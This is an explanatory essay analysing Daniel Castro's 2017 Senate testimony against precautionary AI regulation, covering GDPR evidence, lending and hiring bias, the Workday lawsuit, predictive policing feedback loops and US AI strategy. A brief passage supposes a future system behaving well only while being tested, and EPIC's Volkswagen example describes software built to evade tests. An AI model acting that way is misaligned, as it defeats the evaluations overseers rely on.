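# Daniel Castro's 2017 Senate testimony against precautionary AI regulation

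## The hearing, the witness and the two principles

On 12 December 2017, Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst in Washington, testified about artificial intelligence (AI) before a subcommittee of the United States Senate. He asked the federal government to speed up the adoption of AI and not to make anyone prove that an AI system is safe before putting it to use. He opposed that rule, known as the precautionary principle, and wanted to replace it with what he called the innovation principle.

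### The hearing

Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, chaired the hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Communications, Technology, Innovation, and the Internet. The committee said in its notice, *Committee Announces Hearing to Examine the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), that the hearing would examine the benefits of AI in the digital economy, how developers build the algorithms, and what practices would ensure proper use. Wicker's opening remarks, printed in the committee's hearing record, *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), focused mostly on the benefits. He wanted to hear about commercial applications and keeping the United States in the lead. But he also raised the issues of unrepresentative data, bias, privacy, cybersecurity and jobs, and he thought AI would not raise productivity unless consumers trusted it.

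Brian Schatz of Hawaii, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was more worried. He complained that AI systems can reach conclusions without showing their reasoning, that some algorithms discriminate against minorities, and that there was still no federal AI policy. He planned a bill to create an independent federal commission that would coordinate the at least sixteen agencies involved in AI and address the ethical questions. He also wanted the government to stop buying or using AI systems that it cannot explain. This was the most precautionary idea in either senator's opening remarks, and it covered only the government's own systems. Schatz added that many existing laws "work just fine" for AI.

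Five witnesses had five minutes each:

- Cindy Bethel, a computer scientist at Mississippi State University, builds robots for police SWAT teams and a robotic therapy dog. She asked for a "light regulatory touch".
- Daniel Castro spoke for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank.
- Victoria Espinel ran BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association. She asked for more open government data, more research money and more training for workers.
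- Dario Gil was the IBM vice president in charge of AI and quantum computing. IBM was also a member of Espinel's association.
- Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House. The committee added him to the list a week before the hearing.

No witness represented a consumer or civil rights group. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, sent a letter, which the committee printed at the back of the record.

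### Castro and ITIF

In 2017, Castro was vice president of ITIF and director of its Center for Data Innovation, which promotes policies for wider use of data. ITIF was founded in 2006 and describes itself as a nonprofit, nonpartisan institute that works to accelerate innovation and boost productivity. It professes "a considered faith in markets" but rejects a romantic view of free markets and limited government, and it wants the state to pay for research and skills. Castro took the same mixed position in his testimony, where he wanted the federal government to spend more on AI and restrain it less.

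ITIF was a small organization funded mostly by donations. Its tax return for March 2017 to February 2018, *Form 990* (2018), lists 27 employees and revenue of $3.74 million, of which $3.49 million came from contributions and grants. *Our Supporters*, ITIF's recent list of donors who gave more than $10,000 in a year, includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, along with drug companies, telecoms firms and a few charitable foundations. The list doesn't show who donated in 2017, but several of these companies build AI and would bear much of the cost if the government ever required proof of safety. That is a good reason to check Castro's claims against outside evidence, though it doesn't make any of them false.

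### The state of policy in late 2017

The United States had published a federal plan for AI research in October 2016, but it had no AI statute or national strategy. The European Union and China were moving faster. The EU had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which included new rules on automated decisions and would apply from May 2018. In July 2017, China's State Council had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

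That same month, the entrepreneur Elon Musk asked a meeting of US governors for swift and decisive government oversight of AI (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). He called AI a rare case where "we need to be proactive in regulation instead of reactive" (Futurism, 2017, *Elon Musk*), because by the time governments react it will be too late.

### Strong and weak precaution

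In *Digital Decision-Making*, his written statement for the hearing, Castro (2017) defined the precautionary principle as the view that new technology "must first be proven safe before it can be used". This is the strong form of the principle, which prohibits a new technology until the person who wants to use it proves that it is safe.

ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a much fuller treatment published fourteen months after the testimony, makes the burden of proof explicit. It accepts the strong principle for some technologies, giving nuclear power as an example because a mistake could be catastrophic. ITIF's case against precautionary AI regulation therefore depends on the factual claim that AI's risks are mostly modest and reversible. Someone who thinks AI resembles nuclear power could accept ITIF's reasoning and reach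 the opposite conclusion.

The weak form is much less demanding. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed to at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. It doesn't ban anything or put the burden of proof on the developer, and it covers only measures that are cost-effective.

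Castro's statement deals only with the strong form, which some people came close to holding. ITIF's 2019 report cites a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament wanted AI and robotics research to follow the precautionary principle. It also cites a proposal from the same year by Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, for a national board that could audit, monitor and license "major" algorithms. Musk's remarks fit the weak form better, since he wanted oversight to start early and did not, in those remarks at least, ask for proof of safety before use. Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University also use something like the weak form. On Emotional AI's page *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, precaution means weighing possible future harms and acting before full certainty. A reader could agree with Castro that requiring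 proof of safety is too much and still side with Rosner and Bakir.

### The innovation principle and permissionless innovation

Castro said that under the innovation principle, policymakers should address risks as they arise, or leave them to market forces, and should not hold back progress over "speculative concerns". He thought this especially useful when people fear a technology before the public understands how it works.

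That leaves open when a government may regulate at all. In 2019 ITIF proposed that it should do so only when it is reasonable to expect that other forces (markets, tort law, existing rules) will not suffice and the potential harm is more than minor. It also said that rules should harm innovation as little as possible and that penalties should fall on those who cause harm. This test came later and is more permissive of regulation than the one sentence in the testimony, so it can't simply be read back into what Castro told the Senate.

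A lot depends on what counts as "speculative". The Rio wording allows action on a serious threat before the science is certain, while Castro's wording forbids restraint based on speculation. Neither sets a threshold of evidence, and much of the dispute about AI concerns harms for which there is some evidence but no proof.

A related idea, "permissionless innovation", was already current in debates about internet policy when Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, wrote a book defending it. In the year of the hearing, Thierer, Castillo O’Sullivan and Russell (2017) applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*. They wrote that experimentation should "generally be permitted by default" unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. They gave the approach three attributes: no prior restraints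 except as a last resort, policy based on evidence instead of worst-case hypotheticals, and a preference for bottom-up remedies such as social norms, self-regulation and the common law over regulators' commands. They also placed the burden of proof on whoever wants the precaution, whereas Castro did not say who carries it.

ITIF and Mercatus differ little on regulatory restraint. Both treat the American internet of the 1990s as the model and Europe as the warning. ITIF's 2019 report cites Thierer's book on permissionless innovation several times, and the Mercatus paper quotes ITIF's president approvingly. The Mercatus position is not absolute, since Thierer and colleagues accept that more public oversight may be appropriate when police or courts use AI to predict crime or inform sentences.

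The two principles differ more clearly on what else the government should do. Castro wanted a publicly funded national strategy to promote the use of AI in American industry. ITIF later distinguished its principle from an "almost completely hands-off approach" and from libertarianism. Thierer and colleagues were mostly concerned with preventing barriers to innovation, although they too discussed help for workers who lose their jobs to automation.

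### One lending tool, four rules

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI tool to decide who gets a loan. Nobody knows yet how often the tool will refuse people who would have repaid, or whether it will wrongly refuse one group more often than others.

Under strong precaution, the bank cannot start until it shows that the tool is safe. Someone must decide whether "safe" means no wrongful refusals at all or no more than human loan officers make. The first standard amounts to a ban. Weak precaution lets the bank start, but a regulator can require something affordable, such as a small trial or a human check on refusals, without waiting for proof of discrimination.

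Under the innovation principle, the bank launches the tool, and the existing law against discrimination in lending applies from the first day. If the tool does harm, the regulator acts against the bank. Castro gave a similar example of good policy, which was to make sure that financial regulators have the skills to oversee companies that lend by algorithm. Under permissionless innovation, the bank also launches the tool. An unknown error rate does not by itself justify delay, and anyone who wants a delay has to bring evidence of serious harm.

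Suppose the bank gets 10,000 applications a year, and its loan officers wrongly refuse 5 percent of applicants, or 500 people. If the tool would wrongly refuse only 3 percent, 200 more people are wrongly refused each year the bank waits for proof than if it had launched the tool. If the tool would wrongly refuse 8 percent, launching it first leads to 300 additional wrongful refusals in a year. Nobody can know the tool's error rate before the launch. Castro's principle depends on the first case being much more common and on somebody quickly noticing and fixing the second.

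Noticing harm is harder than it sounds. A bank can see which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, unless it lends to some of them to find out. In this example, the harm could go on for years without "arising" in any way a regulator would see.

### Narrow AI and AGI

Castro thought that many fears about AI came from confusing two kinds of AI. One was narrow AI, which he described as "somewhat like a technological savant", good at one kind of task and useless at others. The algorithms behind Siri, Apple's voice assistant, can interpret a spoken command but cannot drive a car or read a medical record. Other algorithms can do those jobs, but each is limited to its own.

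Strong AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical system that meets or exceeds human intelligence and can apply it to any type of problem, just as one human brain can learn to drive, cook and write code. Castro wrote that the fears that AI will wipe out humanity or eliminate most jobs stem from the notion that AGI is "feasible, imminent, and uncontrollable". He expected computers that "fully mimic the human brain" to exist only in Hollywood scripts for the foreseeable future.

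The innovation principle relies on this distinction to decide which fears count. Fears that depend on AGI are treated as speculative, so they cannot justify holding the technology back. Bias in a lending tool remains a problem for ordinary regulators and competitors to address. Castro's definition of AGI is inconsistent, though. A system could match people at every kind of problem without mimicking the brain, so doubts about mimicking the brain don't settle whether AGI as he first defined it is far off.

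Thierer and colleagues made nearly the same distinction and expected most AI of the next few decades to remain "weak and highly specialized". Castro described only two "very distinct types", but they allowed for degrees. They considered a program that can tell cat breeds apart a stronger AI than one that reads zip codes, even though both are narrow.

### What Castro wrote and what he said aloud

The printed record contains two versions of Castro's testimony, the spoken statement on pages 8 to 10 and the written one on pages 10 to 16. The two principles appear only in the written version, in one paragraph on page 15. The spoken version also doesn't mention AGI.

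Castro began with the economic case, citing trillions of dollars in value, rival countries with their own strategies, and five things the federal government should do to keep up. He turned to oversight near the end, where he said that the United States "should not replicate the European approach to AI" and named two European rules, a right to an explanation of automated decisions and a right to human review of them. He repeated the three preferences from his written statement: sector-specific policies over comprehensive regulation, outcomes over transparency, and action against firms that cause tangible harm over action against those that make harmless missteps.

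Castro's two targets, the European approach and the precautionary principle, are different. A company that must give its customers an explanation can still launch its product without first proving it safe, so the two rules Castro named in his spoken testimony fall outside his own written definition of precaution. Thierer and colleagues asserted a connection, describing the EU's whole approach to digital technology as "rooted in the precautionary principle". Castro left his readers to infer one. ITIF's web summary of Castro's *Digital Decision-Making* (2017) also omits precaution and presents the testimony as a call for a national strategy. A senator who heard Castro speak but never read his written statement would have come away with much the same impression, along with a warning about Europe.

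## The argument against precaution, premise by premise

Castro's case against precaution depends on five premises, which appear across his written statement, his exchanges with senators and the answers he sent in after the hearing. Some of these premises have held up much better than others.

### The gravest fears assume AGI

Both AI experts who spoke about AGI supported Castro's view that it was nowhere in sight. Felten saw no clear technical path to AGI, and his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee advised policymakers to concentrate on narrow AI for at least the next decade. Gil thought AGI was "decades away at best".

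Gil's reply to Cruz supported Castro's argument less than it seemed to. Gil said that practitioners would all put AGI at 20 or more years away, and that this is scientists' code for "we just don't know". Castro needed to show that AGI is far off, and scientists' uncertainty about when it will arrive doesn't show that.

Felten had a better argument, which doesn't depend on a forecast. He called today's risks "baby versions" of the ones AGI would bring, so sensible policies for today would also be good practice for later. That works if the risks grow gradually and the same remedies remain effective, but less well if a more capable system brings a new kind of problem, such as behaving well only while being tested.

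The division into narrow AI and AGI no longer fits current models well. In 2026, a single general-purpose model can write and test software, translate, interpret photographs, summarise a medical record and work on research mathematics. It has too many skills to be narrow AI, but it isn't AGI as Castro defined it, because it can't handle every type of problem. Castro said a human brain easily learns to drive, cook and write code, and these models do only the last of those well. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers stopped treating narrow AI as the whole subject well before the end of Felten's decade.

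Some grave harms don't require AGI. Wicker asked Gil whether an AI system might itself decide to launch a cyberattack. Gil said it was possible, and Felten compared it to computer viruses, which already spread on their own. Schatz raised the danger of autonomous weapons being hacked. Castro's distinction addresses the fear of a runaway superhuman machine, but it doesn't show that narrow systems can't cause a disaster.

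### Light data rules helped the American internet

Castro credited America's success in the internet economy "at least in part" to its simpler data protection rules. He warned that the GDPR would raise the cost of AI in Europe, partly because it grants rights to explanation and human review and limits the use of data for new purposes.

Castro gave the example of a company that wants to automate its whole lending business. He told Wicker that it "basically can't do that", because any rejected applicant could ask for a human appeal and the company would have to employ people to hear appeals. He added that a foreign competitor might escape the rule, although licensing prevents this in some industries.

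The cost of appeals depends on how many applicants file them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender refuses 40,000 applicants a year, that 5 percent of them appeal, and that each appeal takes half an hour. The appeals would take 1,000 hours a year, or about half of one employee's time. If all 40,000 appealed, the work would take 20,000 hours and a staff of ten or more. Castro did not estimate how many would appeal.

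The GDPR is also narrower than Castro made it sound. Article 22 covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate such a decision when a contract requires it or the customer explicitly consents, as long as the customer can get a human to step in and contest the result. The binding articles require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", but only the non-binding preamble mentions explaining an individual decision. Companies may also use data for new purposes if these are compatible with the original one. American lenders already had a similar duty to explain decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must give rejected applicants the main reasons if asked, and many send them automatically.

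Research on the GDPR's economic effects gives Castro some support. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to the American figures, the weekly number of EU deals fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6 percent. Their data covered only the first few months under the law, when investors may have been waiting to see what it meant.

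*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) covers a longer period, following 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the entry of new ones. That is a large loss, even if nobody would miss some of those apps.

Neither study isolates the effect of the two rights that Castro warned about. App developers and start-ups faced consent rules, record-keeping and the threat of fines whether or not they automated any decisions. So the evidence is much stronger for his general claim that heavy data rules discourage new products than for his claim about AI lenders.

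The EU Court of Justice has since strengthened both rights. In December 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that sells scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. This closed a loophole that let the bureau claim it only supplied a number and the lender claim a clerk had decided. In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that the company had to explain intelligibly how the system had used the customer's data, and that handing over a complex formula was not enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh those secrets against the customer's right.

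Castro was therefore right to take these rights seriously, because they proved enforceable. But the rules have burdened automated lending without ending it, since SCHUFA was still scoring borrowers more than five years after the GDPR took effect.

### Competition corrects bias

In his written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, Castro argued that "one company's hidden biases are another company's business opportunities". If a lender's algorithm keeps refusing members of a minority who have good credit, other lenders can make money by accepting them.

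In an example that again uses invented numbers, a lender's tool refuses 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group, 900 of whom would have repaid. Each repaid loan earns $600 and each default loses $4,000. A rival that lends to all 1,000 earns $540,000 from the repaid loans and loses $400,000 on the defaults, so it makes $140,000 without any regulator stepping in.

Suppose that both lenders buy their scores from the same vendor, and that the vendor's model wrongly predicts that only 800 of the 1,000 will repay. The rival then expects to earn $480,000 and lose $800,000, so it refuses them too. The loans would still be profitable, but neither lender knows this, and since nobody makes the loans, nobody learns that the model is wrong. Shared data can cause the same problem. Castro specified minorities "who have good credit", which assumes that their credit records are accurate. If the records are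 biased, every lender who uses them will make the same mistake.

Shared vendors are common in hiring. More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, whose tools help employers sort job applications, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday points out that each customer chooses and configures its own features, so customers don't all apply the same filter. Still, an applicant whom the software ranks poorly at one company can't count on an independent assessment at the next. An employer with hundreds of applicants also loses little by overlooking a good one, so it has a weaker profit motive to avoid such mistakes than a lender does.

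Competition can also leave part of the bias in place. A rival lender that spots the good borrowers only has to beat their next best offer, so it can still charge them more than equally reliable borrowers from other groups.

Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and colleagues (2022) found such a gap in American mortgages, in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, guaranteed many of the loans they studied. The two companies bear the risk of default and set their fees by credit score and loan size relative to the home's value, so lenders had no credit-risk reason to charge different rates to borrowers in the same fee category. Black and Latino borrowers still paid more. The researchers estimated the total at over $450 million a year, including government-insured loans. The gaps at online lenders were similar to those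 at traditional lenders on Fannie and Freddie loans, and smaller on some government-insured loans.

That is a mixed result for Castro. Competitors had a clear incentive to undercut the higher rates but did not eliminate them. However, the online lenders were no worse than the traditional ones and sometimes better, which fits his other claim that automation can reduce human bias.

### Existing law already covers the harm

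Castro wrote that companies cannot use AI to get around laws against discrimination, so the country doesn't need new laws just because a machine has replaced a human decision-maker. Senator Tom Udall of New Mexico challenged him in a written question. Udall understood Castro to have said that regulators would not need to intervene, and cited a study of AI and résumés in which applicants with European American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. (The figure matches a famous 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which the employers were human.)

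In his answer, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, Castro went further than in his testimony and said that regulators "will need to continue to intervene" to prevent discrimination in hiring. He recommended disparate impact analysis, in which a company checks whether its system harms a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. Regulators could also identify criteria known to have such an effect and discourage companies from using them. He also wanted Congress to consider protecting workers against discrimination over sexual orientation and gender identity, so he did see gaps in existing law, but he thought they had little to do with AI.

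Castro acknowledged that disparate impact analysis requires data. That data can be hard to get, because American law generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, except for mortgages and in a few other cases. A lender may therefore have to guess its customers' race before it can check whether it treats them fairly.

The best test of Castro's premise so far is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it, and in July 2024 she allowed much of the new version to proceed (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

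Workday is a software vendor and was not one of the employers Mobley wanted to work for. Lin still accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to its software (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*). She also found that Mobley had adequately stated disparate impact claims under three federal laws, all decades old.

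Later rulings mostly went the same way. In 2026 Lin held that the federal law on age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In June she allowed a claim to go forward that the software penalises signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies all the allegations and says its tools assess only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

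Castro was right that old laws can apply to new software, but it is less clear whether they work well. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group. She will hear arguments on a wider class action in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate. Few similar lawsuits have been filed, and experts told Reuters that one reason may be that many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI. This is a problem for Castro's view that transparency matters less than outcomes, since people can't sue over a decision they don't know a machine helped to make.

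The federal government has also abandoned the tool that Castro recommended to Udall. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had supported Mobley and cited its own guidance on algorithms and adverse impact. It later deleted that guidance, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact cases, arguing that the theory pushed employers into racial balancing (Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). Private plaintiffs like Mobley can still bring such claims. But the protection that existing law offers depends on the willingness to enforce it, which Castro's argument took for granted.

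### Errors can be fixed after they appear

Castro thought bias would be easier to remove from software than from people. Changing a company's culture can take decades, while programmers can revise code in days or weeks, and he noted that Google changes its search engine 500 to 600 times a year. In a written answer to Senator Maggie Hassan, he added that mistakes by AI are not a problem "unless these mistakes go undetected", so the amount of oversight should match the risk.

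Schatz had already described a case in which detection fails. He told Gil that a predictive algorithm given a police department's past crime records "works every time". The police go where it sends them, find more crime there and add it to the records. He worried that bias in an algorithm would be more permanent than the judgment of individual sheriffs, and that a vendor could refuse to show how its product worked. Gil replied that researchers were developing ways to make predictions without using legally protected characteristics. Those methods don't address the feedback loop, which can occur with only location and arrest data.

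If two districts have the same amount of crime but police have patrolled one more heavily, they might have recorded 60 offences there and 40 in the other. Suppose software then sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, where it finds ten offences a week, while nobody records any in the other. After ten weeks the count is 160 to 40. The prediction has come true every week, and the data look far more lopsided than at the start.

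Lum and Isaac (2016) tested something close to this in *To Predict and Serve?*, running a real predictive policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and colleagues (2018) showed mathematically how such a system can keep sending officers to the same places regardless of the true crime rate. Their remedy is to count fewer of the offences that officers discover where the software sends them most often.

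The remedy is a fairly simple change to the data, as Castro would have predicted. But someone first had to suspect the system, even though its own results kept making it look correct.

Fixing the code also doesn't undo some harms, such as months in jail or a pedestrian's death. Cindy Bethel told Senator Richard Blumenthal that self-driving cars were still worse than people at coping with erratic drivers, and a company that learned this from crashes would learn it only after people had been hurt. Castro's condition that oversight should match risk leaves room for such cases, and he expected the Department of Transportation to have its own requirements for autonomous vehicles. But once he allows these exceptions, he can't use the speed of software updates as a general argument against checking a system before its release.

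### Castro's rule and two alternatives

Castro had a good reason for preferring sector-specific rules. He told Hassan that self-driving cars and automated stock trading need very different kinds of oversight. He also put outcomes ahead of transparency, telling Cruz that financial regulators should do more than ask to see an algorithm. They should measure whether its results are fair and better than what came before. He summed up his preference as "fewer cops and more sandboxes". A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, usually on a limited scale and with some rules relaxed.

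A sandbox is fairly cautious. It lets a company start without proof of safety, but limits the damage while people learn what the product does. Someone who favours weak precaution could support it. Castro's preference for penalising tangible harm over harmless missteps is harder to defend, because it gives regulators little reason to act on a near miss.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) took nearly the opposite position, arguing in its letter to the committee that Congress must regulate AI to ensure accountability and transparency. It cited secret scoring in criminal sentencing, border control and even youth tennis, where it had asked the Federal Trade Commission to make a company publish its rating algorithm. EPIC wrote that people who lose a job or a loan because of an opaque system cannot tell whether the decision was accurate or even about them.

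EPIC also attacked judging a system by testing its inputs and outputs. It argued that designing software to evade a test is "almost trivial", citing Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. The example is a good warning about laboratory tests, but it also partly supports Castro, because researchers exposed the cheating by measuring outcomes under real conditions, in this case exhaust fumes from cars on the open road.

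Felten took a position between the two. Like Castro, he saw no need for special AI regulation, and he thought transparency had serious limits because the code may contain trade secrets, the data may be private, and even a system's designers can struggle to predict what it will do. But he didn't want to wait for harm. He borrowed a method from safety engineering in which the developer states which safety or fairness properties the system has, and under what conditions, and supports those claims with design reviews, laboratory tests, automated analysis and monitoring during use.

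For the lending tool, that might mean a claim that, on loans of a certain size, its rate of wrongful refusals does not exceed a stated percentage for any ethnic group, along with the test results. Outsiders could check the claim without seeing the code. Felten admitted that the method was not ready for routine use, and he did not propose that a regulator demand the evidence before launch. If a regulator did, his method would come close to the precautionary principle, though it would require proof of a specific claim instead of safety in general.

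### Who was proposing strong precaution?

Nobody at the hearing asked for a general rule that AI must be proven safe before use. Schatz told Castro that he didn't think anyone in the Senate was talking about "European style regulation". Schatz's proposal to keep unexplainable AI out of government would not have required proof of safety. EPIC wanted disclosure and accountability. Felten explicitly rejected a standard of perfection, although he wanted organisations to experiment in a safe environment until they had "justified confidence" that replacing human decisions with AI would be an improvement.

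Bethel, the witness who had asked for a light regulatory touch, came closest to the strong principle. When Hassan asked her in writing how developers could make AI reliable for people with disabilities, she answered that such products would need extensive testing and user studies or clinical trials to ensure their safety before being sold to the public. For this class of products, some of them close to medical devices, she accepted much of the rule that Castro had told the Senate to reject, though she also warned against restrictive laws during research.

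## The call for federal support and faster adoption

The national strategy that Castro wanted rested on an argument about competition and came with five requests to the federal government.

### Why use mattered more than invention

In his written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, Castro argued that policymakers' primary goal should be to integrate AI into American industry. He expected companies that use AI to have an "enormous advantage" over those that don't. He therefore wanted the government to start with traded sectors, the industries that compete with foreign firms. If American carmakers are slow to adopt AI, their customers can easily buy foreign cars, whereas barbers don't face foreign competition.

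There is some evidence for this advantage. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI. But this may be because productive firms are quicker to try new tools. Nine in ten executives said AI had not changed productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

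Manufacturing and agriculture, the sectors most associated with foreign competition, have not led in adopting AI. According to Census Bureau data in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, information, professional services, education and finance lead in AI use, while manufacturing is in the lower half and agriculture lags behind. Some of the leading industries, especially software, also export a lot.

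Castro told the senators that other countries were already trying to become lead adopters, and he described four of them:

- **Canada** launched a strategy in March 2017 to train more AI researchers, set up three research centres, support the national research community and lead thinking on AI's ethical and legal implications.
- **China** planned to match the leading countries by 2020 and make major breakthroughs by 2025, on the way to its 2030 goal. It also intended to make high school students take AI classes.
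- **Japan** published a roadmap in May 2017 for developing and commercialising AI, focused on productivity, mobility and health. It also promoted telemedicine and self-driving vehicles to make up for a shortage of workers.
- **The UK** used its November 2017 budget to fund 450 PhD researchers, create a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and make data easier to obtain through "data trusts".

These examples are better evidence for having a strategy than for putting adoption first. Canada's goals were about research, and of the four plans, only Japan's, as Castro described it, was mainly about using AI. His evidence that China was overtaking the United States, a count of papers published and cited in fields such as deep learning, measured invention rather than adoption. China moved closer to putting adoption first in August 2025, when its State Council set targets for AI agents and smart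 devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

The United States announced its own AI strategy in February 2019, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Congress followed with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Many companies, researchers and officials wanted such a strategy, and there is no evidence that Castro's testimony caused either measure.

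### Research funding

Castro wanted the government to spend more on the research priorities it had published in 2016, particularly in areas where industry was unlikely to invest, and to coordinate the spending better across agencies. He put federal spending on AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015. Felten told Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas that private companies already spent much more. But companies underinvest in basic research because they can't keep all the gains from a discovery, as Espinel noted in a written answer printed by the Senate Commerce Committee. She cited the economist Jason Furman's figure that the federal government paid for 60 percent of basic research.

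Under the 2019 order, agencies had to make AI research a priority but received no new money for it. The 2020 Act set up a White House office to coordinate the work and authorised nearly $4.8 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation (NSF), but Congress still has to provide the money each year.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes an Energy Department platform that will combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data for AI research. At the hearing, Gil had similarly recommended to Moran that the department combine its high-performance computing with AI.

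The wider research budget has been less secure. For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion while protecting AI research. Congress rejected most of the cut and provided about $8.75 billion. Such a cut would hurt even a protected AI programme, because it recruits from the same university departments that would lose other grants.

### Skills and immigration

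Castro asked for better education, retraining and diversity programmes, and for immigration policies that would let American businesses recruit and keep skilled computer scientists. He got some of what he wanted on education in April 2025, when Trump signed an order to promote AI teaching in schools and created a White House task force to run the effort.

Immigration policy moved against what Castro had requested, more directly than policy on any of his other requests. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had told agencies to make visas easier for AI experts to get, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 payment, for an initial twelve months, on new H-1B visa petitions for skilled workers outside the country. A start-up that wanted to hire a foreign computer scientist from abroad at $150,000 a year would have to pay two-thirds of a year's salary before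 the person started work.

### Regulatory barriers

Castro wanted federal and state regulators to look for rules that stop companies from using AI in transport, health care, education and finance. He didn't name any, so his testimony doesn't show how much such rules were holding companies back.

The 2019 order started a review of this kind. In the guidance that followed in November 2020, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asked agencies to make plans to reduce barriers to AI. It also warned them against a precautionary approach that holds AI to an impossibly high standard, a warning very close to Castro's position.

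Trump's second administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for examining and removing "onerous regulations", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In September 2025, the White House asked the public to identify federal rules that hinder AI. Castro had asked for a review of which rules were a problem, while the Action Plan was based on the view that many were.

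### Data sharing

Developers need large amounts of accurate and representative data, and Castro wanted the government to supply more of it, such as standard datasets for testing text analysis and facial recognition. Espinel asked Congress to pass the OPEN Government Data Act, which Trump signed in January 2019 as part of a larger law. The act requires agencies to publish their data in machine-readable form by default, with exceptions including privacy and security. OMB did not issue its main guidance on how to comply until January 2025.

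Castro also wanted agencies to help companies share data, as the Department of Transportation was trying to do for the safety of automated vehicles. In 2021 the department's road safety agency instead ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Companies have little reason to volunteer evidence of their own failures, so a mandate was probably the more reliable way to get it. Mandatory reporting also helps regulators notice harm, which the innovation principle depends on.

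### Official statistics on AI use

Castro asked the Census Bureau to consider how to track AI adoption, as the government had once tracked rural electrification. The bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey asked companies about AI, and in September 2023 the bureau added questions about AI to a survey that now goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. At first, only 3.7 percent said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*.

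By late 2025 the figure was about 10 percent. The Census Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to between 17 and 20 percent for December 2025 to early May 2026, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). For the two weeks to 4 October 2026 it was 24.6 percent (Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

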